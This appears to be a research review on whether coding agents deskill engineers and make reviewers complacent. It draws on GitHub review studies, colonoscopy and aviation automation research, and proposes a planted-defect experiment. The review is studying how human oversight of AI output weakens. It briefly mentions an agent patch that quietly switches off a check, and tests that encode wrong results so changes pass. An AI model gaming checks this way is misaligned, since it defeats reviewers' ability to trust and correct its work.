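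Managers may not notice a loss of skill, because people's output with AI is a poor guide to what they can do alone. In Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, said that people who use AI tools are "basically borrowing skills from the AI". In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles unaided, then with AI available on request, then unaided again. In the last round, people who had asked for AI solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, against 3.86 for people who had not. Middle-round results overstated final performance by an average of 0.22 puzzles a minute for people who had asked for AI, and slightly understated it for people who had not. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, which would explain some of the difference in final scores.

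### Where the next senior engineers come from

If AI keeps beginners from developing skill, companies will see the effect years later, when those beginners should be ready to review other people's work. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) quotes a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News who called this a "Catch-22", because using AI well takes an experienced engineer, but engineers become experienced by working without an AI that does everything for them.

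Companies could run short of senior engineers because they hire fewer juniors or because the juniors they hire learn less, and the two effects multiply. Suppose a group of companies hires 100 juniors a year and 40 of them eventually become good senior engineers. If the companies hire 80 instead, and only 30% of those become good senior engineers, they end up with 24. Hiring would have fallen by a fifth and the success rate by a quarter, but the supply of senior engineers would have fallen by 40%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

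*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, warns that companies that stop hiring junior developers now will have no senior developers in five to ten years. It cites entry-level hiring and the decline of coding bootcamps, short courses that train people for their first programming job. One bootcamp, Momentum Learning, closed in April 2024, and its co-founder blamed AI's influence on entry-level jobs. A founder's explanation for a closure is weak evidence, and companies would run out of senior developers only if junior hiring stopped altogether. A company can also hire senior engineers from its competitors, although an industry as a whole can't.

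The trial gives some reason for concern about learning, since the third of AI users who ended up leaving all the coding to the assistant scored less than 40%. Juniors also learn from having their work reviewed. Practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample describe a senior engineer's comments on one pull request shaping how a junior approaches the next twenty, and complain that AI reviewers rarely pass on knowledge like this. A junior whose code comes from an agent and whose review comes from another AI would miss both ways of learning. In *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*, a talk on engineering careers, Allan (2026) argues that AI tools also put a company's institutional context at risk. This matters for review because some of the faults that only experienced people catch break unwritten rules.

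The prediction may be too pessimistic. An AI assistant will explain code to a junior at any hour, which few senior colleagues will do, and participants in the trial who used it that way did as well as those who worked alone. Participants also had an incentive to hurry and only one session to learn in, whereas a junior who has to maintain the same system for a year has more reason to understand it. Coding agents are too new for anyone who began their career with them to have become a senior engineer, so no study has followed such people that far.

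### What happens to experts

No published study appears to have tested experienced developers working unaided before and after a long period of AI use, so there seems to be no direct evidence for or against the claim that AI is eroding senior engineers' skill. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* cites a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks and took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. The trial did not measure whether anyone had become worse at working alone. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* recorded how engineers saw their work over time rather than what they could do. The indirect evidence comes from other kinds of work.

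People lose skills they stop using. A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues covered studies in which people learned a task and then went without practice. It found that the loss grew with the length of the gap and was greater for mental tasks than for physical ones. Programming is a mental task, so this supports the general worry. But engineers who use agents still read, test and reject code every day, so the meta-analysis is a better guide to what happens to their ability to write a program from scratch than to their reviewing.

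Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher at the Hanken School of Economics in Helsinki, described to Scientific American a study of accountants who had used an automated system, which did not involve AI, for more than a decade. When they no longer had it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Professionals can therefore lose working knowledge on the job, at least when a machine does the whole task for many years. Engineers who hand an agent one kind of work completely, such as setting up servers, may lose their skill at that work in the same way.

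Colonoscopy resembles code review more closely, because a doctor viewing the bowel through a camera is also looking for faults that are easy to miss. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged about 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. It was on only some days, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

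The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower after the AI arrived.

Critics doubt that the comparison is fair. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the two groups probably remain after the adjustment. She also points out that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination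 barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which summarises the published objections, describes this as hard to reconcile with a loss of skill. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because advanced adenomas tend to be large, and a doctor losing skill might miss the small ones first.

Even if the fall was real, lost skill is not the most likely explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the system arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also asked whether someone with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, or had simply changed their habits. The doctors were still getting practice, since they did 648 examinations without AI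 in the later period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when it is off. The study that people cite most often for skill decay among experts could equally be evidence of overload or inattention.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested whether using AI causes a lasting loss of skill. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. Three of them did better than before and three did worse. The trial's margin of error allows for a modest decline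 but not one as large as the Polish study found, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the effect lasts only as long as doctors are using AI for some of their work. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI. Their detection rate with it was 26.7%, no better than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues mention that some doctors found its sound alerts disturbing. Doctors who ignored the AI would be unlikely to lose skill because of it, so the trial would be weak evidence about engineers who rely heavily on agents.

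A separate study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced, which the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a reassuring signal. But the study ran for three years, and Pedersen and colleagues warn that doctors may have improved with experience over that time, which could hide a loss of skill. Sánchez (2026) reviewed the clinical research in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concluded that it does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

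The studies of accountants and doctors suggest that the amount of delegation matters. Accountants who delegated completely for a decade lost some of their working knowledge, while any effects on doctors after a few months of partial delegation may not have been loss of skill. Experienced engineers now range between these extremes. Most of the Anthropic staff surveyed in 2025 could fully delegate little of their work, so they were closer to the doctors, but agents have since become much more capable.

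### Would lost coding skill make reviewers worse?

Engineers who write less code still use their judgment, because they review more. Agarwal and colleagues' theory includes this counterargument alongside the worry about lost skill. Careful review gives people a chance to learn, and one practitioner in the sample wrote that reviewing AI-written changes "develops a critical eye for subtle bugs". Bosu and colleagues found that reviewers leave more useful comments on files they have already changed or reviewed, which fits this view but does not show how much of the benefit came from reviewing alone. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the two people who had the AI write the code and then questioned it scored highest, but two people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

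Reviewing code probably teaches engineers less than debugging it, because the feedback is weaker. An engineer who misunderstands a bug finds out when the fix doesn't work. A reviewer who misunderstands a change may approve it, and the defect may not surface for months. Someone else, or an agent, may then fix it, so the reviewer could keep making the same mistake without knowing. A team could correct this by telling reviewers about the defects they missed.

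According to the theory, AI review tools make reviewers more skilled, but only in the sense that reviewers catch more defects or work faster with the tool's help. The logic puzzle results suggest that performance with help is a poor guide to whether the same reviewer would catch more alone. This might not matter to a company that always has the tool, as long as the tool and the reviewer don't miss the same defects.

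Some engineers accept that their skills are fading but expect to recover them when needed, as one member of Anthropic's staff said in its survey. The Norwegian results are compatible with this, since any effect of the AI on experienced doctors had mostly gone by the time the researchers measured them without it. Quick recovery would make the loss much less serious for an engineer who has to start writing code again, since they could take a few weeks to get back into practice. It would help less with review, because a reviewer who no longer notices a certain kind of fault will approve changes that contain it without realizing they need practice. It also wouldn't help people who never had the skill.

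The skills that fade may also not be the ones engineers need for review. Engineers who delegate will forget some syntax and the details of libraries they no longer use, but Anthropic expects this knowledge to matter less as AI tools spread. Other changes are harder to interpret. Among the 48 people surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, those with at least five years' experience reported a larger shift away from using debuggers and breaking down problems. Respondents reported only small differences in how much they write, restructure and fix code. The researchers do not know whether breaking a problem down by hand still matters when an engineer is directing an AI. Earlier research found that programmers used debuggers less than expected even before AI, so some engineers who now use them less may never have used them much.

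Shen and Tamkin's results count against this reply, at least for beginners. They tested the skills they thought oversight requires and found the largest gap in debugging, the skill closest to catching defects. A reviewer who can't tell why code fails will struggle to predict that it will fail. But beginners' difficulty in learning to debug doesn't show that experts forget how, and experts may keep that ability long after they have forgotten the syntax.

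The reply is stronger if knowledge of the codebase matters more to review than general experience, as research tentatively suggests. An engineer could then get noticeably worse at writing code and still catch almost as many defects, provided they kept up their knowledge of the system. A study could test this by measuring engineers every few months on coding without AI, knowledge of their own system, and finding defects planted in a set of changes. If their catch rate tracked their knowledge of the system rather than their coding skill, time spent reading the agents' code would do more to preserve their reviewing ability than time spent writing code by hand.

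## Do reviewers check AI-written code less closely over time?

Reviewers can become less attentive without losing any skill. The Polish doctors who found fewer growths after an AI system arrived may have been as skilled as ever but paid less attention when it was off. Inattention can probably set in faster than skill decay, and it can end as soon as the reviewer has a reason to look hard. An observer would struggle to tell it apart from lost skill, since either would lead a reviewer to approve more changes and raise fewer objections.

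### Seven months of reviews on GitHub

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined this question most closely in *Habituation at the Gate*. They suspected habituation, in which people respond less and less to something they meet repeatedly, as researchers have documented with aviation checklists. They used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents submitted to GitHub projects between January and July 2025. They kept the 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 of these pull requests, which gave them 11,429 reviews. Nearly all of those reviews concerned GitHub Copilot, Devin, OpenAI Codex or Cursor. They then compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

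The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Both figures are low because most reviews contain only comments, and a reviewer may comment several times before approving. Weighting each reviewer equally gives nearly the same rise, from 30.5% to 36.6%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change.

Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines of code, with the average falling 22%, from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Over the same span, the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. That time includes waiting in a queue, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading. Yu and colleagues think that reviewers had longer backlogs and inspected each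 change less.

They also report a much larger rise in approvals, of 14.5 percentage points, from 27.9% to 42.4%. They pooled the reviews, divided them into ten steps from reviewers' first to their latest, and compared the first step with the last. This comparison can mislead if the two steps contain different reviewers. Half of the 400 reviewers wrote 17 reviews or fewer, so if the last step held only reviews with high serial numbers, it would contain only the most prolific reviewers, who might always have been more lenient.

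This is probably not the main reason for the larger figure. The first five steps average 29.3% and the last five 36.7%, close to the 30.1% and 36.8% from splitting each person's own record. The larger figure is larger mostly because it compares the two ends of a gradual rise instead of its two halves. A steady climb that separates the halves by 6.7 points would separate the first and last steps by about 12. But the pooled figure is weighted toward heavy reviewers. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up, gives almost the same ten numbers and attributes them to only the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, who wrote about three-quarters of the total. The rise of about six points is therefore a better guide to the average reviewer.

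The follow-up uses the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews, so it is not independent evidence. It adds an analysis of the wording of 10,104 comments. The researchers expected comments to become vaguer as reviewers became habituated, so they measured how varied the vocabulary was, how predictable the words were, how often a comment referred to a specific piece of code, and whether it asked the author to do something. None of these declined steadily. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last. Reviewers wrote fewer comments over time, but those comments stayed about as long and specific as before.

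The researchers also used a language model to compare the meaning of each person's earlier and later comments. The comments changed more than chance would produce, but in different directions. Some of this change could come from reviewing different kinds of work. The result fits poorly with the simplest version of habituation, in which reviewers gradually stop thinking and type empty phrases. It fits better with reviewers who examine some changes properly and approve others with little scrutiny, or with code that has less to object to.

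### Better agents or weaker checking?

All four agents received updates during 2025, so approvals may have risen because the code got better. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. A reviewer who approves every change in which they spot no fault would approve more changes if the code had fewer faults, even while checking just as closely.

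| Period | Faulty changes | Faulty changes spotted | Changes approved | Faulty changes approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| Late, if the agent improved | 72 | 63 | 37 | 9 |
| Late, if the reviewer looked less closely | 80 | 63 | 37 | 17 |

Approvals rise from 30 to 37 and the number of objections is the same in both late periods, but slightly fewer faulty changes get past the reviewer when the agent has improved, compared with 70% more when the reviewer has become inattentive. This weakens one of Yu and colleagues' main arguments. They found that comments fell most among reviewers whose approvals rose most, and argued that a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more while inspecting just as carefully. But a careful reviewer would also leave fewer comments on better code, because there are fewer problems to raise. They also think the fall in comments was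 too large for rational trust alone to explain, but we can't judge that without knowing how much the code improved.

Reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient about everything, because their approval of human-written code fell over the same period. The researchers collected 11,415 reviews of 6,618 human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025 reviewers approved agents' work less often than people's (30.7% of reviews against 37.8%). By June the approval rate for agents' work was about 10 percentage points higher than for people's, partly because the rate for people's work had fallen to 29.1%. This comparison is looser than the one within individual reviewers, since it uses monthly averages and only 728 people appear in both groups of reviewers. It still suggests that something changed specifically in agents' pull requests or in how reviewers treated them. Either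 better agents or growing complacency about agents would produce this result.

Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date, because better agents would raise approval for everyone at the same time. They fitted a statistical model for each reviewer and found that approval rose with the number of reviews the person had done and hardly at all with the date. But each person's review count also rises over time, and the typical reviewer provided only 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate. Experience could also raise approval without making reviewers less careful, because someone who both directs an agent and reviews its work may learn which tasks it does well and stop giving it the others.

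Another check looked at people who had reviewed code from more than one agent. Their approval rose by 8.7 to 9.8 points for Copilot, Codex and Devin, so improvement in only one agent is unlikely to explain the rise, though improvement in all of them could. The comparison also rests on only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and approval fell for Cursor, which accounted for 10 of them.

According to the follow-up, the cleanest test is to count the defects found after the changes were merged. If the changes reviewers approved late in the period were no buggier than those approved early, the extra trust was deserved. AIDev does not include that information. The agents have also become much more capable since July 2025, so even a firm answer for that period might not describe the same reviewers today.

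### More agent changes get a human look

Agarwal and colleagues turned to practitioners' writing partly because their own GitHub measurements were hard to interpret. They sampled 3,000 projects that had received pull requests from both agents and people, and collected the projects' histories up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent pull requests that projects merged had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to roughly 12%, close to the share for human-written pull requests, which stayed near 14% throughout. At least half of the projects reviewed nearly everything in every month, so the other projects account for most of the change. The median time to merge an agent pull request also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026.

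Agarwal and colleagues point out that this runs in the opposite direction to Yu and colleagues' finding. Both can be true, because Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone looked at a change, while Yu and colleagues measured how reviewers' behavior changed as they saw more changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that people review half of an agent's changes and find 60% of the defects in those, so they catch 30% of all defects. If they later review 88% of the changes but find only 50% of the defects in them, they catch 44% of all defects, even though each reviewer has become less careful. Reviewers' individual catch rate would have to fall below about 34% before the team caught fewer defects than at the start.

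The two trends may be connected, since a project that starts reviewing every agent change gives the same people more to review. Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, before most of the decline that Agarwal and colleagues measured, so reviewers may have changed their habits since then.

The growth in review may be less reassuring than it sounds, because Agarwal and colleagues counted a pull request as reviewed even if the only person who commented was the one who submitted it. On average across projects, the submitter was the only commenter on 40.1% of agents' pull requests, against 21.5% of human-written ones. A person who submits an agent's code is only a partly independent reviewer. They didn't write the code, so they may notice its faults, but they did write the instructions, so they are poorly placed to notice that they asked for the wrong thing.

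Some of the apparent change could also come from better records. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma et al., 2026) reports that 84% of agents' pull requests to popular projects in AIDev had either no recorded review or reviews only by other agents. It cautions that maintainers may read a change without commenting. If more projects began requiring visible approval, the share of changes recorded as unreviewed would fall even if people read no more than before.

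One pattern in Agarwal and colleagues' data looks more like sensible trust than complacency. Projects that merged agents' work unreviewed did so for 69% of changes to tests, 41% of changes that reorganised code without altering its behaviour, and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written work, the rate barely varied by type. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects were choosing what to review by how risky it seemed. Reviewing low-risk changes less is reasonable, but doing so for tests is questionable. If an agent writes a test that expects the wrong result, later changes can pass it by producing that result.

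### Why tidy code lowers suspicion

Reviewers can treat a change's appearance as a clue to its quality. Confusing names and leftover fragments suggest that the author was in a hurry and probably made other mistakes too. An agent writes tidy code whether or not the logic is right, so tidiness is no longer a good reason to review a change less closely.

Agarwal and colleagues call this *surface plausibility*, and in their theory it makes reviewers read less deeply and so catch less. One practitioner in their sample wrote that "seniors are rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". Reviewers who distrust AI-written code read every line, catch more and take longer. Practitioners said that seeing an agent give different answers to the same request made them more suspicious of it. An agent that becomes more consistent would therefore give its reviewers less reason to be on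 guard.

In the survey reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 64.9% of the 239 respondents said they start out trusting an AI-written pull request less than a human-written one, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving it. This fits the start of Yu and colleagues' data, when reviewers approved agents' work less often than people's. It is also consistent with the later data, since people can begin suspicious and relax as nothing goes wrong, perhaps without noticing.

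*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code. They may have been more careful with it, or the code may have needed more correction.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for duplication that tidy code might hide. They compared every new function in 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI, with the functions the project already had, and scored each pull request by its closest match. Agents averaged 0.29 and people 0.15, which means that agents more often rewrote something that already existed. Duplicates are a maintenance risk because a developer may fix a bug in one copy and miss the other. Yet across a larger set of 3,858 pull requests, reviewers' comments on agents' work contained less anger and disgust than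 their comments on people's work. Huang and colleagues think that reviewers check whether the code works, find that it does, and don't ask whether the project already had code that did the same thing.

The evidence for that explanation is thin. A reviewer who writes polite comments may still be paying attention, and might be less annoyed with an agent simply because no person was careless. The duplication figures come from a single project, and the emotion classifier was trained on general English, not code reviews. The duplication itself is easier to believe. To notice it, a reviewer has to know the codebase well enough to remember that the other function exists, so one with comprehension debt could miss it even while paying full attention.

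*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) had 385 participants review a change and accept or reject a suggested revision to it. The revision was correct or wrong, the code was simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, but the label made no statistically supported difference. This suggests that any complacency about agents comes from what reviewers see over time, rather than from merely knowing that an AI wrote the code. A single session cannot reproduce the effect of seeing tidy code and a long run of changes without trouble.

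### Why reviewers miss rare faults

If agents improve, reviewers will see fewer faults, and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets on a screen, in a task modelled on airport baggage screening. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and have since found it in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and signs of cancer in breast scans.

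The main explanation is that people stop searching sooner. After many images without a target, they need less evidence to decide that the next one is empty, so they inspect less of it. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes most of the resulting errors as incomplete searches, in which the person never looked at the target. Mind wandering may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute the misses mainly to lapses of attention.

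Neither explanation involves losing skill, since a screener who has checked a hundred bags without finding a knife still knows what one looks like. Expertise doesn't remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport security officers also missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

These experiments are closer to code review than the vigilance research that Bainbridge drew on. In classic vigilance tasks, people watch for a signal that appears briefly and then vanishes. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that screeners and radiologists instead examine a complex image that stays in view until they choose to move on, as a reviewer does with a pull request. People with unlimited time can still miss things if they choose to stop early.

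The effect is less alarming when measured by the number of misses rather than the miss rate. If half of 1,000 bags contain a weapon, searchers who miss 7% let 35 weapons through. If only 10 of the bags contain a weapon and searchers miss 30%, they let 3 through. Similarly, fewer defects could escape review even if better agents lowered reviewers' catch rate, unless the amount of code grew enough to cancel the gain. The remaining defects might be worse than average, though, because neither the agent nor the tests would have caught them.

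The effect may not carry over to code. Baggage searchers know roughly what a weapon looks like and take seconds over each image, while a reviewer may read for half an hour without knowing what kind of fault to expect. Faults were also common in the agents' work that METR's maintainers reviewed, and they rejected about half of the changes that passed their tests. But a reviewer who often asks for better names or simpler structure may almost never see a security hole, or a patch like CodeStory's that quietly switches off a check. If the effect depends on how often each kind of fault appears, reviewers could stay alert to common problems while getting worse at noticing rare, serious ones.

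### An experiment with planted defects

Past reviews don't show whether reviewers became complacent or were right to trust the agent, because nobody knows how many of the approved changes were faulty. Researchers could tell the difference by planting faults themselves. The experiment with labelled revisions came close, since its researchers knew which suggestions were wrong, but its participants did not work with one agent for months.

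Suppose experienced engineers review an agent's changes to a system they know well, over several months. Everyone receives the same number of changes each week, so that a growing queue can't explain the results. Some changes contain a planted fault, modelled on real ones such as the SymPy patch, and an automatic block stops those changes from reaching users even if a reviewer approves them. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, get an agent whose fault rate stays at one change in 20. The other half get an agent whose fault rate falls from one in five to one in 20. The researchers tell everyone the true rates throughout, so that nobody relaxes merely because the agent is better than they first expected.

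Reviewers with justified trust would keep checking the unchanging agent's code as closely as before, since they have no new reason to trust it. If they spend less and less time on its changes and catch a smaller share of the faults, they are becoming complacent. With the improving agent, reviewers can sensibly save some effort, but it matters where they save it. Suppose the faults are spread across both trivial and dangerous changes. Reviewers with justified trust would skim the edits to documentation and keep reading the code that handles payments, while complacent reviewers would skim both.

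To separate inattention from a lack of skill, the researchers would end by giving everyone a last batch of changes and warning them that at least one is faulty. Equally experienced engineers who had never worked with the agent would review the same batch, in case it was harder than the earlier ones.

Recording what reviewers look at would help explain why they miss particular faults. Eye-tracking studies found that radiologists had never looked at the area around more than a third of the cancers they missed. They had looked at the others but failed to recognise them. The same method could show whether a reviewer who approved the SymPy patch had opened the two functions that reveal the fault.

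The planted faults would have to be rare, because frequent ones would reduce the inattention the experiment is meant to measure. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, and only one worked. They inserted bursts of trials with frequent targets and told people how they had done, which also led people to raise more false alarms. An experiment that planted a fault in every third change and gave reviewers the answer each time would train them in a similar way.

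Because the planted faults must be rare, the experiment needs many reviews. To detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50% with conventional statistical confidence, researchers would need reviewers to meet nearly 400 planted faults in each of the early and late periods. At one fault in 20 changes, that is about 15,000 reviews for the unchanging agent alone, more than the 11,429 that Yu and colleagues analysed. A hundred engineers could do this by each reviewing three changes a day for ten weeks, which a large software company could arrange with its existing pull requests.

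## How does this compare with what automation did to pilots?

Aviation researchers have long run experiments much like the one with planted defects, using flight simulators to make the automation fail on purpose and record what the pilot does. Airlines automated their cockpits decades before coding agents existed, so many pilots have spent most of their careers supervising machines. The research on whether people monitor automation closely is separate from the research on whether pilots can still fly without it, and the two have different implications for code review. People who compare engineers with pilots often overlook this distinction and conclude only that automation makes pilots worse.

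### Watching the automation

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some, the routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed either low or high throughout. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

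After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Some of the constant routines performed poorly, so even a poor system seems able to cause complacency if it is predictable. This fits the practitioners who grew more suspicious of an agent when it gave different answers to the same request. A coding agent's reliability changes with each new version, but it mostly improves, and the changes come months apart.

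When participants only had to monitor the automation, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Their attention failed only when they also had to steer and manage fuel. Most reviewers have their own code to deliver, so they are closer to the participants who were also flying the aircraft. A heavy workload may therefore help cause complacency, and a team that sees both problems may not be able to treat them separately.

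Each person took part for only two hours, so the experiment can't show what months of supervision do, and it doesn't show whether experts resist the effect. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that they don't. Complacency appeared in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias, in which people fail to act when the system gives no alert or follow its advice when it is wrong, also appeared in both groups, in teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

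If this applies to code, seniority gives little protection against inattention, and telling senior engineers to be careful will not help much. A second approver might not either. But the review predates coding agents by more than a decade. It covers people who used alarms and decision aids, which give a short answer to accept or reject, while a pull request gives a reviewer far more to examine.

### Hand-flying and the thinking behind it

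Pilots use hand-eye skill to scan the instruments and move the controls, and cognitive skill to keep track of where they are, remember which step comes next and recognise when an instrument is wrong. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees' hand-eye skills had lasted well, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.

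Airline pilots fly regularly but hand much of the work to machines. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how this affects each kind of skill. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a full simulator for about five hours. A second pilot, working for the researchers, did routine jobs on request but offered no advice.

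A modern airliner has several automatic systems. The autopilot moves the controls, the autothrottle sets engine power, and the flight director shows a pilot flying by hand which control movements to make. A flight management computer stores the route and guides the aircraft along it, and another system warns the crew when something breaks. The researchers could remove each system separately.

The pilots still flew well by hand. All 16 had received considerable training in flying without an autopilot or flight director, but only two said they still practiced it at least sometimes. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8% of cases with full automation and 15% with neither autopilot nor flight director. With so few pilots, this difference could easily be chance. When the pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, partial automation was worse than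 none. They missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases while hand-flying with the flight director and autothrottle on, but in only 2 of 32 with both off. Casner and colleagues suspect that the autothrottle, or the pilots' understanding of it, causes trouble when the autopilot is off.

Navigation was much worse. The researchers switched off the flight management computer and asked the pilots to find their way using radio beacons, as they had all learned to do. Only one of the 16 got through the arrival, the approach and the climb away without a significant error. Four pilots read a lower altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Seven misjudged where to abandon the landing, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning it. Almost all of them still remembered how to operate the beacon equipment, but they had stopped checking where they were and what had to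 happen next.

The researchers also disabled the failure warnings and broke some instruments. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five never looked at the other altimeters and drifted off their assigned altitude. When the researchers made every airspeed reading false, 15 of the 16 followed the readings until the control column shook, a warning that the wings were about to lose lift. Half of them set it off four times or more. Pilots who said their airline sometimes trained them on puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

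About every two minutes, except during failures, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time on full automation and 7% of the time when flying entirely by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and this correlation accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots keep their cognitive skills only if they actively follow what the automation is doing. But easily distracted pilots may always have been weaker navigators.

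The experiment can't prove that these pilots lost any skill, because it has no tests from before they flew automated aircraft. Still, all 16 had trained in beacon navigation, and errors of this kind would be surprising in people who had mastered it. The pilots were also volunteers. Other aviation researchers (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues) warn that skilled pilots are more likely to volunteer for such tests, so the average pilot may be worse than these 16.

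Reviewing code depends mostly on the kind of skill that failed in the simulator. A reviewer needs a mental picture of the system, a sense of what should come next and the habit of checking a suspicious result against another source. Remembering syntax is closer to scanning instruments, so the engineer at Anthropic who had lost only lesser skills may well be right not to worry about them. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because none of the 16 pilots had practiced beacon navigation, whereas a reviewer who works through a difficult change is practicing diagnosis. If Casner and colleagues' explanation is right, reviewing would preserve the skill of engineers who follow the agent's reasoning but do little for those who only glance at the result.

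### Recent practice against total experience

Hand-flying can also suffer from neglect. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots at one airline, each just after a regular licence check that none of them had failed. They flew an approach with one engine shut down, a crosswind, and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle, then had to abandon the landing because cloud hid the runway. An examiner rated 78% of them at the standard the airline wanted and 22% as tolerable but weaker. A second examiner watched 16 of the flights and gave the same rating on 15.

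Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their speed more steadily, and this recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation in steadiness. Total flying hours had no significant relationship with any measure of performance. Ebbatson tested recent practice against 74 measures and found 12 significant relationships, where chance alone would produce about four. Most of the 12 concerned how pilots moved the controls rather than how closely the aircraft kept to its path, so the effect on safety is less clear than the effect on technique.

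Pilots also choose how often they fly by hand. A confident pilot may switch the autopilot off more often and would have flown the test well anyway. Some pilots told Ebbatson that they felt trapped, because flying by hand meant more work and a greater risk of straying outside the limits, but leaving the automation on meant losing the skill. An engineer under a deadline faces much the same choice about whether to write code without an agent.

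Haslbeck and Hoermann largely avoided this problem in *Flying the Needles* (2016) by comparing pilots whose jobs gave them different amounts of practice. An airline's roster department randomly picked 126 pilots, and each flew a simulated approach without the autopilot. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) reprints the details of the four groups of pilots.

| Group | Pilots | Average total flight hours | Average landings in the past 30 days |
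|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
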